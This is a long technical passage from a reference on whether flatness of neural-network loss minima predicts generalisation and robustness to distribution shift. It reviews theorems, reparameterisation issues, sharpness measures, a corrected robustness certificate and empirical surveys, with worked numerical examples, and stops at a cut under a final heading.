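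For a neural network, the equivalent of heating an RNA molecule would be a shift in the inputs that disturbs its internal calculations much as small changes to its weights do. Slightly blurred or noisy photographs might have this effect. A harmful request in a language that the safety training never covered is probably closer to growing yeast on a medium where it needs a gene it had not been using. In such cases, flatness measured beforehand is a poor predictor of what will happen.

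## What theorems about flatness establish

Theorems about flat minima can state the conditions for robustness more exactly than a comparison with yeast or viruses. Most of them concern the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's loss on its training data and its loss on fresh examples from the same source. A network generalises well when this gap is small. Extending such a theorem to distribution shift requires further assumptions, and in the best-developed attempt these matter more than flatness.

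### Short descriptions and noisy weights

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a flat minimum takes few bits to describe. If a weight has curvature h and the loss may rise by at most t, the weight can be off by √(2t/h), so a weight with 100 times the curvature needs ten times the precision, or about 3.3 more bits. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that they also wanted the minimum to be equally flat for each weight, because they did not think flatness alone guaranteed a short description.

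A short description limits how much of a network's success can be luck. At most 2^k networks have a description of k bits. If k is small compared with the number of training examples, n, it is unlikely that any of these networks fits the examples much better than it fits the source they came from. To make this exact, someone has to fix the code before seeing the data and choose a small probability of failure, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network with a k-bit description then has an error rate on fresh examples of at most

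training error rate + √[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.08 for 1,000 bits and 0.26 for 10,000. At 200,000 bits the term exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that any error rate satisfies it.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") use random noise where the older argument used rounding. They compare two clouds of networks. The prior, P, is a cloud that the analyst chooses before seeing the training data, for example noise of size ρ on each weight around the network's starting point, w₀. The other cloud, Q, has the same noise around the trained weights, w. For losses between 0 and 1 and n independent training examples, a standard form of the bound is

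average true loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n],

again with probability at least 1 − δ. The true loss is the expected loss on a fresh example from the training distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P. For these two clouds it equals ‖w − w₀‖² / 2ρ², so it grows with the distance that training moved the weights and shrinks as the noise gets larger.

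Flatness affects the bound through the average training loss under Q, which is the training loss at w plus the average-case sharpness at radius ρ. Suppose training moved the weights a total distance of 10, again with 50,000 examples and δ at 0.05. The square root is 0.22 at a ρ of 0.1, but 2.24 at a ρ of 0.01, which makes the bound vacuous. The larger noise adds little loss at a flat minimum, so the bound is useful there. At a sharp minimum, either the sharpness or the square root is large.

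The guarantee covers the average noisy copy of the network, and the trained network only indirectly. It also depends on how far the weights moved, so two equally flat networks can have very different bounds. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) notes that theorems linking sharpness to generalisation for general architectures typically include a term for the size or number of the weights. Most importantly for an evaluator, the theorem bounds loss on the training distribution, so it does not apply to deployment inputs from a different one.

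### A bound that allows for distribution shift

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, proved a bound that does apply. They divide the space of possible examples, where an example is an input together with its right answer, into K cells. A network is robust with respect to these cells if its loss varies little inside each one. The robustness constant, ε, is the most by which the loss on any example can differ from the loss on a training example in the same cell. If M is the highest possible loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

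deployment loss ≤ training loss + M·d + 2ε + 3M √[(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n].

The distance d compares the share of training examples in each cell with the share of deployment examples there, and adds up the absolute differences. For example, there might be two cells, one for photographs taken by day and one for those taken by night. If the training set is 70% day and 30% night and the deployment sample is 40% day and 60% night, d is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A shift that only moves examples within their cells adds nothing to d, which is the advantage over earlier bounds that count every difference between the distributions.

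For a given set of cells, flatness affects only ε. A second theorem in the same paper gives a limit of the form

ε ≤ ½r² × (cκ + 4Lr/3).

Here κ is the sharpness measure, the squared length of the trained weights multiplied by the trace of the Hessian. The term r is the distance from the worst-fitted training example in a cell to a point in that cell where the loss is lowest, L limits how fast the curvature changes with the input, and c depends on the number of examples, the input dimension and the width of the network. The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, where the incoming weights are random and fixed and only the output weights are trained. It assumes that the inputs have bounded length, and it holds with a certain probability over the random weights. It does not cover language models, which have many layers, all of them trained.

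Zou and colleagues also analyzed ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and showed that a stronger penalty lowers both κ and ε. The trace of the Hessian, which includes the penalty's own curvature, rises with the penalty, but in their formula κ still falls because the weights shrink faster. The more robust model is therefore sharper when measured by the trace alone, so the example supports small weights at least as much as flatness.

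The M·d term is the main difficulty for safety evaluation. Once half of the deployment examples fall in cells that contain no training examples, d is at least 1, and the bound exceeds the highest possible loss however flat the minimum is. Larger cells reduce d, but they raise ε because each holds more varied examples. If a harmful request in a language left out of safety training shares a cell with its English translation, ε has to cover the difference between refusing in English and possibly complying in the other language. If the request has its own cell, it adds to d. Very small cells do not help either, because with 50,000 training examples the bound's last term alone reaches M at about 4,000 cells.

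### Why a bound need not rank models correctly

An upper bound limits how large a model's error can be, but the model with the lower bound can still have the higher error, even when both bounds are correct. For example, one model might have a bound of 0.3 and an actual error of 0.25, while another has a bound of 0.6 and an actual error of 0.1. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of the VC dimension, which measures how many different labellings a class of models can fit. In classical bounds, a higher VC dimension is a reason to expect worse generalisation, but in practice it typically correlates with better generalisation.

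Even among the flattest minima, flatness can fail to distinguish models that generalise from models that don't. Wen and colleagues studied two-layer networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their input is positive, trained to compute the product of the first two entries in a string of plus and minus ones. They proved that if the neurons have no bias term (a constant added to a neuron's input), every minimum with the lowest possible Hessian trace generalises well, given enough examples relative to the length of the string. With bias terms, the network at one of the flattest minima gives the correct output for every string, while the network at another, equally flat, is correct only on the training strings.

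The second network memorises. It has one neuron per training string, and each neuron activates only on its own string, so the network outputs zero on anything new. With strings of length 30 and 100 training examples, it is right on 100 of about a billion possible strings. It can still be flat because, for a network that fits its training data exactly under squared loss, the Hessian trace depends only on how sensitive the outputs at the training inputs are to the weights. This dependence on training inputs alone is also why no sharpness score could detect the weights on the dark edge pixels described earlier. Here it allows a flat network to fail without any distribution shift.

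Neurons that rarely activate but have large weights also limit what flatness can guarantee. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that two-layer ReLU networks do generalise at minima flat enough for gradient descent to settle there, but that the guarantee improves with more data at a rate that worsens exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows. For example, if error fell as n^(−1/D) for D dimensions, halving it would take about 1,000 times as much data at 10 dimensions and a billion times as much at 30. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so a better proof could not remove the problem. The bad cases are flat networks with such neurons, a condition the paper calls "neural shattering". Networks with small weights overall do not have this problem, which is a second reason, after ridge regression,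 to suspect that small weights explain some of the generalisation often credited to flatness.

### One function with many sharpness values

Laurent Dinh and three colleagues raised the reparameterisation objection in 2017. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) summarises their result as showing that networks that compute the same function can have largest Hessian eigenvalues that differ by any amount. These networks generalise equally well because they give the same output for every input.

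A network with two weights is enough to see this. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx. Let its loss be ½(ab − 1)². The loss is zero whenever ab = 1, and at those points the Hessian is

[ b²  1 ]
[ 1  a² ],

with trace a² + b². One eigenvalue is zero, because increasing a while decreasing b to compensate leaves the output unchanged. The other therefore equals the trace, and average-case and worst-case sharpness agree in this example that the rescaled network is sharper.

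| Weights (a, b) | Output | Hessian trace | Average-case sharpness at ρ = 0.1 | Adaptive average-case sharpness at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 100.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| (100, 0.01) | x | 10,000.0001 | 50 | 0.01 |

Real networks have the same freedom in many places. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes it for a layer of ReLU neurons. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, as does swapping neurons within the layer.

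In the two-weight network, rescaling can make a minimum sharper without limit but cannot make it flatter than (1, 1) or (−1, −1). *On the geometry of flat minima* identifies the same two points as the flat minima of a closely related loss, (ab − 1)⁴. But a developer can fake flatness in the many networks that contain normalisation layers, because these layers cancel the overall scale of the weights before them. Multiplying those weights by 10 leaves every output the same and divides the curvature along them by 100, so the developer can make a plain flatness score as good as they want by choosing a large enough multiplier.

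The PAC-Bayes bound is still valid at (10, 0.1), but it is weak because both the sharpness and the size of the weights are larger there. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) observes that some flatness-based bounds become vacuous under this kind of rescaling. The problem is with flatness as a measurement. Two settings of the weights that give the same output on every input also do so on every shifted input, so a score that differs between them partly measures something irrelevant to deployment.

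### Repairs that remove the ambiguity

Because adaptive sharpness scales each perturbation to the size of the weight, its average-case version multiplies each weight's curvature by the square of the weight and adds the results. For (1, 1) the sum is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. For (10, 0.1) the curvature is 0.01 along a and 100 along b, so the sum is 100 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 100 = 2. Multiplying by ρ²/2 gives 0.01 in both cases, as in the table. The worst-case version also gives 0.01 for both. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove the general result that if multiplying the weights by a set of constants leaves the function unchanged, adaptive sharpness also stays the same, because the same constants rescale the allowed perturbations and cancel.

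They also describe a case that adaptive sharpness does not cover. If a classifier already gets every training example right, multiplying its final scores by a constant greater than 1 makes it more confident without changing the classes it predicts. As the constant grows, both the loss and the adaptive sharpness fall towards zero. A common remedy is to normalize the scores before measuring sharpness.

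Relative flatness, which Henning Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a layer's curvature multiplied by the squared size of its weights. Zou and colleagues use it as their κ. In the two-weight network it equals a²b² = 1 for either layer, whatever the scaling. Petzka and colleagues split the generalisation gap into two parts, one for how well the training examples represent the distribution and one for how robust the loss is to changes in the network's internal features. Relative flatness addresses the second part, so it does not correct for training examples becoming less representative under distribution shift.

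Transformers, the architecture of current language models, have symmetries that neither repair fully covers. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) starts from the attention mechanism, which sets how much each word draws on the others. The mechanism uses a query matrix and a key matrix, but only their product affects the output, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse leaves the output unchanged. A second pair of matrices in the same layer has the same symmetry, and in a typical layer the two symmetries together make half of the parameters redundant.

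The earlier example shows how this makes adaptive sharpness unreliable if a and b are replaced by two pairs of weights, g = (1, 0) and h = (1, 0), with loss ½(g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ − 1)². Turning both pairs through 45 degrees makes each about (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the output unchanged. The adaptive sum, which is the repaired measure, still falls from 2 to 1, while the plain Hessian trace stays at 2.

da Silva and colleagues therefore treat all settings that the symmetries connect as a single point. They measure sharpness by how much the loss can rise within a given distance in the resulting curved space, where moving along a symmetry covers no distance. They call this geodesic sharpness, after the shortest paths in such a space, which they have to approximate for attention layers. They then tested how well it tracks the generalisation gap in three sets of models, using two ways of measuring distance.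 The table gives rank correlations. A value of 1 would mean that the sharper of two models always has the larger gap, and −1 that it always has the smaller one.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 small linear networks on artificial data | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
| 72 image classifiers fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

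Removing the symmetries strengthened every correlation, which supports the idea that they had been obscuring a real relationship. But the sign of the correlation changes between tasks. Among the ImageNet classifiers, the sharper of two models had the smaller gap in about 85% of pairs, while among the language models, flatter models were better. An evaluator with a new model therefore would not know whether a high or a low score is better, and da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limited value for prediction until someone can explain the sign.

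### A robustness certificate that fails

A robustness certificate gives a distance within which no change to an input can raise a model's loss by more than a stated amount. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) derives one from relative flatness. It concludes that flatness implies robustness close to an input but not far from it. It also concludes that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes, often lie in large flat regions where the model is confidently wrong. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) identifies two separate faults in the certificate.

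The first concerns the proxy that stands in for relative flatness. A classifier's last layer receives a list of features, h, and has a matrix W with one row of weights per class. Multiplying each row by the features gives a score for that class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, p. The proxy is

‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − ‖p‖²),

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all the squared weights. It is never smaller than the exact relative flatness of the layer and is easier to compute.

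Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the scores equally, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can make ‖W‖² arbitrarily large. Suppose there is one feature with value 1, and two classes with weights 2 and 1. The proxy is 1.97. Adding 100 to both weights raises it to about 8,100, although the probabilities are still 73% and 27%. The exact relative flatness is 0.197 before and after. Much smaller shifts can also inflate the proxy. Statisticians often set one class's row to zero as a reference, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, but Opazo shows that this doubles the proxy on average compared with a matrix whose rows average to zero. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) independently cautions that the same quantity can change substantially with scaling or confidence while the classifier's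 decisions stay the same.

An inflated proxy would only make a certificate too cautious, but the second fault makes it unsafe. When an input changes by a small distance s, the loss changes by a slope term proportional to s and a curvature term proportional to s². Walter and colleagues' certificate leaves out the slope term on the grounds that the model is at a minimum. But at a minimum of the average training loss, the slopes of the individual examples only have to cancel, so each one may be far from zero.

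Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with input 1, two in class 1 and one in class 0. The best possible model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. At that point, each class-1 example pulls the model's score up by 1/3, and the class-0 example pulls it down by 2/3. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the certificate's formula allows for. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula certifies input changes of up to 0.0299 as safe, but this change of 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

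The relative error grows as the distance s shrinks, because s² shrinks faster than s. It is therefore largest close to an input, where flatness was supposed to guarantee robustness.

Opazo found the same problem in five trained image classifiers. For each of 2,048 test images, Opazo changed the features entering the last layer in the direction that raised the loss fastest. For changes of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the certificate's main curvature term for every image and every network. At 0.1%, the missing slope term was typically about 11 times the curvature term. Distances calculated from curvature alone allowed the loss to rise by more than the tolerance of 0.1 in 24% of cases.

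The proposed correction has two parts. Subtracting the average row from every row of W gives the proxy its smallest possible value among all equivalent matrices, so it no longer depends on an arbitrary shift. For the certificate, Opazo puts the slope back and replaces the proxy with D, the largest distance between any two rows. A change of size s in the features then raises the loss by at most

G·s + D²s²/8,

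where G is the steepness of the loss at that example. Setting this equal to a tolerance t gives a certified distance of

2t / [G + √(G² + D²t/2)].

In the counterexample, G is 0.231 and D is 0.693. The certified distance for a tolerance of 0.0001 falls from 0.0299 to 0.00043. The corrected bound held in all 71,680 measurements on the trained networks. It was within 4% of the true rise in the median case at the smallest changes, but 38 times too high at changes of 1%.

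The corrected certificate is sound, but little of it concerns flatness. At short distances, nearly all of the bound comes from G, which measures how steeply the loss rises with the features, and low curvature in the weights does not make G small. The certificate also covers only changes to the features. To cover changes to the input, an assessor needs a separate bound on how much the rest of the network can change the features when the input changes. Even then, the certificate covers only inputs close to one the assessor has already examined.

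The proxy has also served as a training penalty, where the same ambiguity means that two identical classifiers can receive different updates.

### The right measure depends on the data

A measure without this ambiguity may still be the wrong one for the task, as Andriushchenko and colleagues show with a diagonal linear network. This model multiplies each input feature by a coefficient βᵢ and adds up the results. It stores each coefficient as a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, so it is the two-weight network repeated once per feature. If the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale, the Hessian trace at a minimum is the sum of uᵢ² + vᵢ² over all features, and the largest eigenvalue is the largest value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² for any single feature.

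Both quantities change when u grows and v shrinks to compensate. Perturbing each weight in proportion to the square root of the ratio of its size to its partner's prevents this. The curvature along uᵢ changes from vᵢ² to vᵢ² × |uᵢ|/|vᵢ| = |uᵢvᵢ| = |βᵢ|, and the curvature along vᵢ also becomes |βᵢ|. Apart from a factor of ρ², average-case sharpness is then the sum of the coefficients' sizes, and worst-case sharpness is the size of the largest coefficient. The more usual choice, perturbing each weight in proportion to its own size, replaces each coefficient's size with its square in both results.

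All four versions depend only on the function, but which of two models counts as flatter depends on the version used. Suppose one model has one coefficient of 10 and 99 coefficients of zero, and the other has 100 coefficients of 0.2.

| Measure | One coefficient of 10 | 100 coefficients of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case (sum of sizes) | 10 | 20 |
| Worst-case (largest size) | 10 | 0.2 |
| Average-case, usual scaling (sum of squares) | 100 | 4 |
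| Worst-case, usual scaling (largest square) | 100 | 0.04 |

The sum of the coefficients' sizes is a good guide if only a few features matter, since it favours models with few non-zero coefficients, but the largest size is a better guide if all the features matter a little. An assessor cannot determine from the loss surface which situation applies.

The derivation is slightly idealised, because its assumption about the features strictly allows only one best set of coefficients, while the interesting case has many. But Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 of these networks on a problem with 200 features, 90% of them irrelevant, and the sum of sizes matched the measured average-case sharpness well. Even this correct measure had a rank correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss, and average-case and worst-case sharpness could rank the networks in opposite orders. This may also explain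 the negative correlations for small linear networks in da Silva and colleagues' table. Their data had equally few relevant features, and they used worst-case measures, which penalise the large coefficients that such data require.

The amount of data matters as well as its structure. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured the volume of the low-loss region around different minima while varying the number of training examples. They found sharp minima that generalise well, but their volumes were so small that training was unlikely to reach them. With more data, the minima that generalised occupied a relatively larger volume. A network's flatness therefore depends partly on the data set used to measure it.

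### Counting the steep directions

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, give the most favourable recent theorem. They argue that the trace and the largest eigenvalue were the wrong summaries of the Hessian, and propose its soft rank. If the eigenvalues are h₁, h₂ and so on, the soft rank is the sum of

hᵢ / (hᵢ + λ),

where λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. A direction with curvature far above λ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one with curvature far below λ adds almost nothing. The soft rank thus roughly counts the steep directions and ignores how steep they are.

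When λ is 0.01, network A from the start of this reference, with a curvature of 1 in 1,000 directions, has a soft rank of 990. Network B, with a curvature of 100 in a single direction, has a soft rank of 1, and multiplying that curvature by 100 would hardly change it. Rescaling the two-weight network also hardly changes its soft rank, which is 0.995 at (1, 1) and 0.9999 at (10, 0.1), and this answers Dinh's objection in that case. As λ approaches zero, both values approach the ordinary rank of the Hessian, which rescaling cannot change.

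Shoham and colleagues prove that when the number of training examples, n, is large, the expected generalisation gap is approximately the soft rank divided by n. With 50,000 examples, this would be about 0.02 for A and 0.00002 for B. The result requires the model to be calibrated, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It also requires the model's errors and its confidence to be uncorrelated with how sensitive its outputs are to the weights. In tests with small networks on three image data sets, the soft rank (computed from a standard approximation to the Hessian) had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the gap, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue.

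This is good evidence that flatness, properly measured, predicts performance on more data of the same kind. The calibration requirement makes the result hard to extend to distribution shift. For uncalibrated models, the gap also depends on the ratio of a model's errors to its uncertainty, and Shoham and colleagues show that this ratio cannot be determined from training data once a model has overfitted. A model that is confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs has this problem. They also note that when a model moves to a new task, whether a flat or sharp minimum is better depends on how similar the curvature is in the two tasks.

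### Whether flatness is a cause at all

Bennett (2026), in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, argues that curvature cannot cause good generalisation, because reparameterising a network can raise its curvature a hundredfold without changing any of its predictions. Bennett's alternative is "weakness", roughly the number of ways of completing the task on unseen inputs that are compatible with what the network has learned. Weakness depends only on what the network does, so reparameterisation does not change it. Bennett proves that choosing the weakest function is the best strategy in the worst case, provided that future demands are exchangeable, and attributes the success of PAC-Bayes bounds to their correlation with weakness.

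The argument is sound against the plain Hessian, but not against measures that reparameterisation leaves unchanged, such as the ordinary rank of the Hessian. A property of the function that these measures capture could still be a cause. Bennett's experiments are suggestive at most. Among 100 networks trained on handwritten digits, generalisation had a correlation of 0.374 with weakness and −0.226 with sharpness. At face value, the negative correlation means that flatter networks generalised better, as the older theory predicts, although sharpness was a less reliable predictor than weakness.

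Bennett also reports that a generalisation advantage linked to training batch size shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 examples to 0.02% with 60,000, and argues that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is a confounder. But the PAC-Bayes bound gives reason to expect the same pattern even if flatness does cause better generalisation, because the generalisation gap it allows narrows as the number of examples grows, leaving less of a gap for flatness to explain.

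An evaluator would more naturally want weakness than flatness, because weakness directly concerns behaviour on unseen inputs. However, the proof assumes that future demands are exchangeable, so that no kind of demand is favoured over another. This assumption fails when people try to get around a model's refusals, because they choose requests they expect to work.

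## Surveys of trained models

Flatness could predict robustness in practice even if no theorem guarantees it. To test this, researchers measure the sharpness and test error of many trained networks and calculate how closely the two correlate. These surveys report positive, negligible and negative correlations, and much of the disagreement arises because they compare different sets of networks.

### How the surveys measure agreement

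Many surveys use Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that looks at every possible pair of models. A pair is correctly ordered if the sharper model also has the higher error. For M models with test errors t and sharpness values s,

τ = 2 / [M(M − 1)] × Σ sign(tᵢ − tⱼ) × sign(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where the sum covers each pair once. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so tau is the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of wrongly ordered ones. If four models have sharpness values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and errors of 10%, 12%, 11% and 15%, five of the six pairs are in the right order and tau is 0.67. Without ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs is (1 + τ)/2. A tau of 0.3 therefore orders 65% of pairs correctly, and a tau of −0.36 orders 32%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

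A positive correlation between sharpness and test error means that flatter models do better, as the flatness argument predicts, and a negative correlation means that sharper ones do. The signs mean the same in surveys that use the generalisation gap instead of test error.

Chance alone can produce a sizeable tau in a small survey. If sharpness and error are unrelated, tau for a survey of M models has a standard deviation of √[2(2M + 5) / (9M(M − 1))], which is about 0.22 for 12 models, 0.10 for 50 and 0.05 for 200.

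Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish the strong hypothesis that sharpness and generalisation are highly correlated from the weak hypothesis that the flattest models generalise well. The weak hypothesis allows some sharp models to generalise equally well, but it would be enough for an assessor who wanted to clear a very flat model for release. Their survey compares only models with the same architecture and training set, and measures sharpness on the same training examples each time, because changing the architecture or the examples would change the loss surface.

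### Early surveys and the first tests on shifted data

Early evidence came from studying batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each weight update. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues found that networks trained with large batches reached sharper minima and did worse on test data. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues surveyed many networks trained with different settings on two datasets of small images, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers), and found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation.

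Dziugaite and colleagues objected in the same year that this kind of survey can hide a measure's failures, and argued for testing whether a measure works across different conditions. For example, a measure with a tau of 0.9 in nine settings and −0.6 in a tenth has a high average of 0.75, but anyone who relies on it in the tenth setting will usually pick the worse model.

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, trained about 12,000 image classifiers to study distribution shift. They used three image collections, each divided into several domains, such as handwritten digits rotated by different angles. For each choice of training domains, they trained 100 networks with random batch sizes, learning rates and similar settings, then tested them on the domains left out of training.

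Sharpness had a Spearman rank correlation of only 0.117 with error on the new domains, and Spearman correlations are usually somewhat larger than Kendall's. Vedantam and colleagues reversed the sign of any measure that correlated negatively, so the direction of the relationship can't be read from this figure. Error on the training domains correlated much more strongly, at 0.712, and a prediction that combined it with sharpness reached 0.710. Sharpness therefore added nothing to the prediction from an ordinary test on the training domains.

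Adding a measure of how strongly a network's outputs respond to changes in its inputs raised the correlation to 0.762. This fits the earlier point that sharpness concerns changes to the weights, whereas distribution shift changes the inputs. But input sensitivity on its own was also unreliable, with a correlation of 0.83 for the rotated digits and close to zero for the other two collections.

Zou and colleagues found a clearer relationship on the rotated digits. They trained small three-layer networks on five rotation angles and tested them on a sixth. They repeated this for each training method with 12 random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. For every method and every held-out angle, sharper networks were less accurate on the new angle. Each group of 12 networks is too small to establish much by itself, but a relationship in the same direction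 in every group is harder to dismiss as chance. The result covers only one mild and regular kind of shift.

### Larger models and harder shifts

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the most thorough survey of this kind in 2023, mainly on transformers. Their main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness, which for most of the image models allowed each weight to change by up to 0.2% of its size. They measured it with and without normalising the network's final scores, and repeated the measurements with other limits and other definitions of sharpness.

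| Models | What differed between them | Correlation with ordinary test error | Correlation with error on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | Near zero or negative | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Randomly chosen fine-tuning settings | No useful relationship | Negative |
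| 50 versions of BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | At most 0.04 | At most 0.04 |
| 200 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation and other settings | Positive within subgroups, 0.30 or −0.36 overall | Unclear |
| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same settings | Not reliably positive, and as low as −0.68 | Unclear |

The 56 vision transformers process an image as a series of patches. Their error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, which was wide enough to test whether sharpness tracks error. Normalised sharpness mainly separated models trained with dropout or a similar technique, which switch off parts of the network at random, from the rest, and this split did not match the one between good and bad models. Without normalisation, the flattest models tended to have the highest error, both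 on ImageNet and on three shifted test sets of artistic renditions, sketches and unusually difficult photographs. Within the dropout groups, models with stronger weight decay did fairly consistently better on the shifted images, but their sharpness did not reflect this.

CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions from a very large data set. When it was fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings, the sharpness of the resulting models did not predict their ordinary test error. On the same three shifted test sets, sharpness and error were consistently negatively correlated, so an assessor who chose the flattest of these models for its robustness would probably have picked one of the less robust ones.

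The BERT results are the closest to a safety evaluation. BERT is an early transformer language model, and other researchers had fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the random seed. All 100 models did about equally well on ordinary test examples. A test set called HANS tests for reliance on shortcuts, such as treating two sentences with the same words as having the same meaning. "The judge saw the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer saw the judge", but a model that only compares the words wrongly labels this an implication. On the HANS subset for this shortcut, the models' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

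Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness in 50 of these models, which performed similarly in ordinary testing but very differently on new inputs. No correlation between sharpness and performance on the new inputs exceeded 0.04, which corresponds to ordering 52% of pairs correctly and is well within the range expected by chance for 50 models. Some correlations were slightly negative.

### Why subgroups and the full set disagree

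The failures on large models might have occurred because transformers differ from older networks, because ImageNet is too large or varied, or because training stopped too far from a minimum for sharpness to reflect curvature. To test these explanations, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained the 400 smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of 1% or less. Half were ResNets, an older design for which earlier studies had reported success.

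Augmentation alters or combines training images to create more varied examples. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation settings, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated, but across all the ResNets the correlation was 0.30 in one measurement and −0.36 in another.

| Group | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 1, 2, 3 | 8%, 9%, 10% |
| With augmentation | 4, 5, 6 | 4%, 5%, 6% |

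Within each group, all three pairs are in the expected order and tau is 1. But in all nine pairs that mix the groups, the sharper network has the lower error. Overall, six pairs are in the expected order and nine are not, so tau is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

Among the vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, sharpness and test error had no strong positive correlation even within groups, and many networks with the same test error differed tenfold in sharpness. For both designs, the flattest networks were not consistently the best, so the weak hypothesis failed too. The relationship was even less clear on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, than on ordinary test images.

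### The learning rate as a common cause

The learning rate scales the size of each training step, and it affects both sharpness and error. Suppose the loss along some direction is ½hx², where h is the curvature and x is the distance from the minimum. The slope is hx, so a step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x. The distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, training cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 20, while with a rate of 0.01 it can settle at curvatures up to 200. High learning rates therefore tend to produce flat minima.

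This derivation concerns ordinary curvature, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same tendency for adaptive sharpness. Higher learning rates were associated with lower adaptive sharpness in the CLIP models and in both kinds of CIFAR-10 network, particularly among CIFAR-10 networks with the same augmentation settings.

The learning rate's effect on error depends on the task. A high rate can help a ResNet that starts from random weights, partly because the added randomness discourages overfitting. In fine-tuning, a high rate can damage what the model has already learned. CLIP's original features came from a far larger data set than ImageNet and were more robust to shifted images. Fine-tuning at a low rate preserved them better, so those models were both sharper and more robust. The correlation between sharpness and error can change sign from one task to another because high rates are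 associated with flatter minima in both cases but with lower error in only one.

Batch size, momentum and weight decay also affect the amount of randomness in training, and Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that surveys that vary these settings mostly capture one underlying trend. If so, the early results on batch size and the later results on many training settings are less independent than they seem.

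### Sharpness in individual layers

A single number for a whole network could hide a more informative pattern in its layers. Abdollahpoorrostam (2024), in *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, looked for such a pattern in CLIP models made by averaging the weights of the original and a fine-tuned model in various proportions. The averaging is meant to improve accuracy on ImageNet without losing robustness. For some fine-tuned models, a mixture does better on shifted images than the original CLIP, but for others no mixture does.

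Tests of nine fine-tuned models on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A gave the same result as before. Overall sharpness was a poor guide to performance, and flatter models did worse. Abdollahpoorrostam then perturbed one layer at a time in four of the models, two that gained from mixing and two that did not. The two that did not gain each had at least one layer with almost no sharpness. In the two that gained, such a layer appeared at the mixing proportion where accuracy peaked, and accuracy fell beyond that point. Randomly setting half of the weights in such layers to zero prevented the collapse in accuracy in two models that did not gain.

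A very flat layer was therefore a warning sign. Such a layer may be flat because the model does not use it, much as a yeast cell does not need some of its genes in its current medium. Disturbing a layer that contributes nothing useful on the new images cannot do much harm. Four models are too few to establish the pattern. The method would also be of little use to an assessor before deployment, because it measures sharpness on the shifted images with their correct labels, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly.

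### Regularised networks and larger training sets

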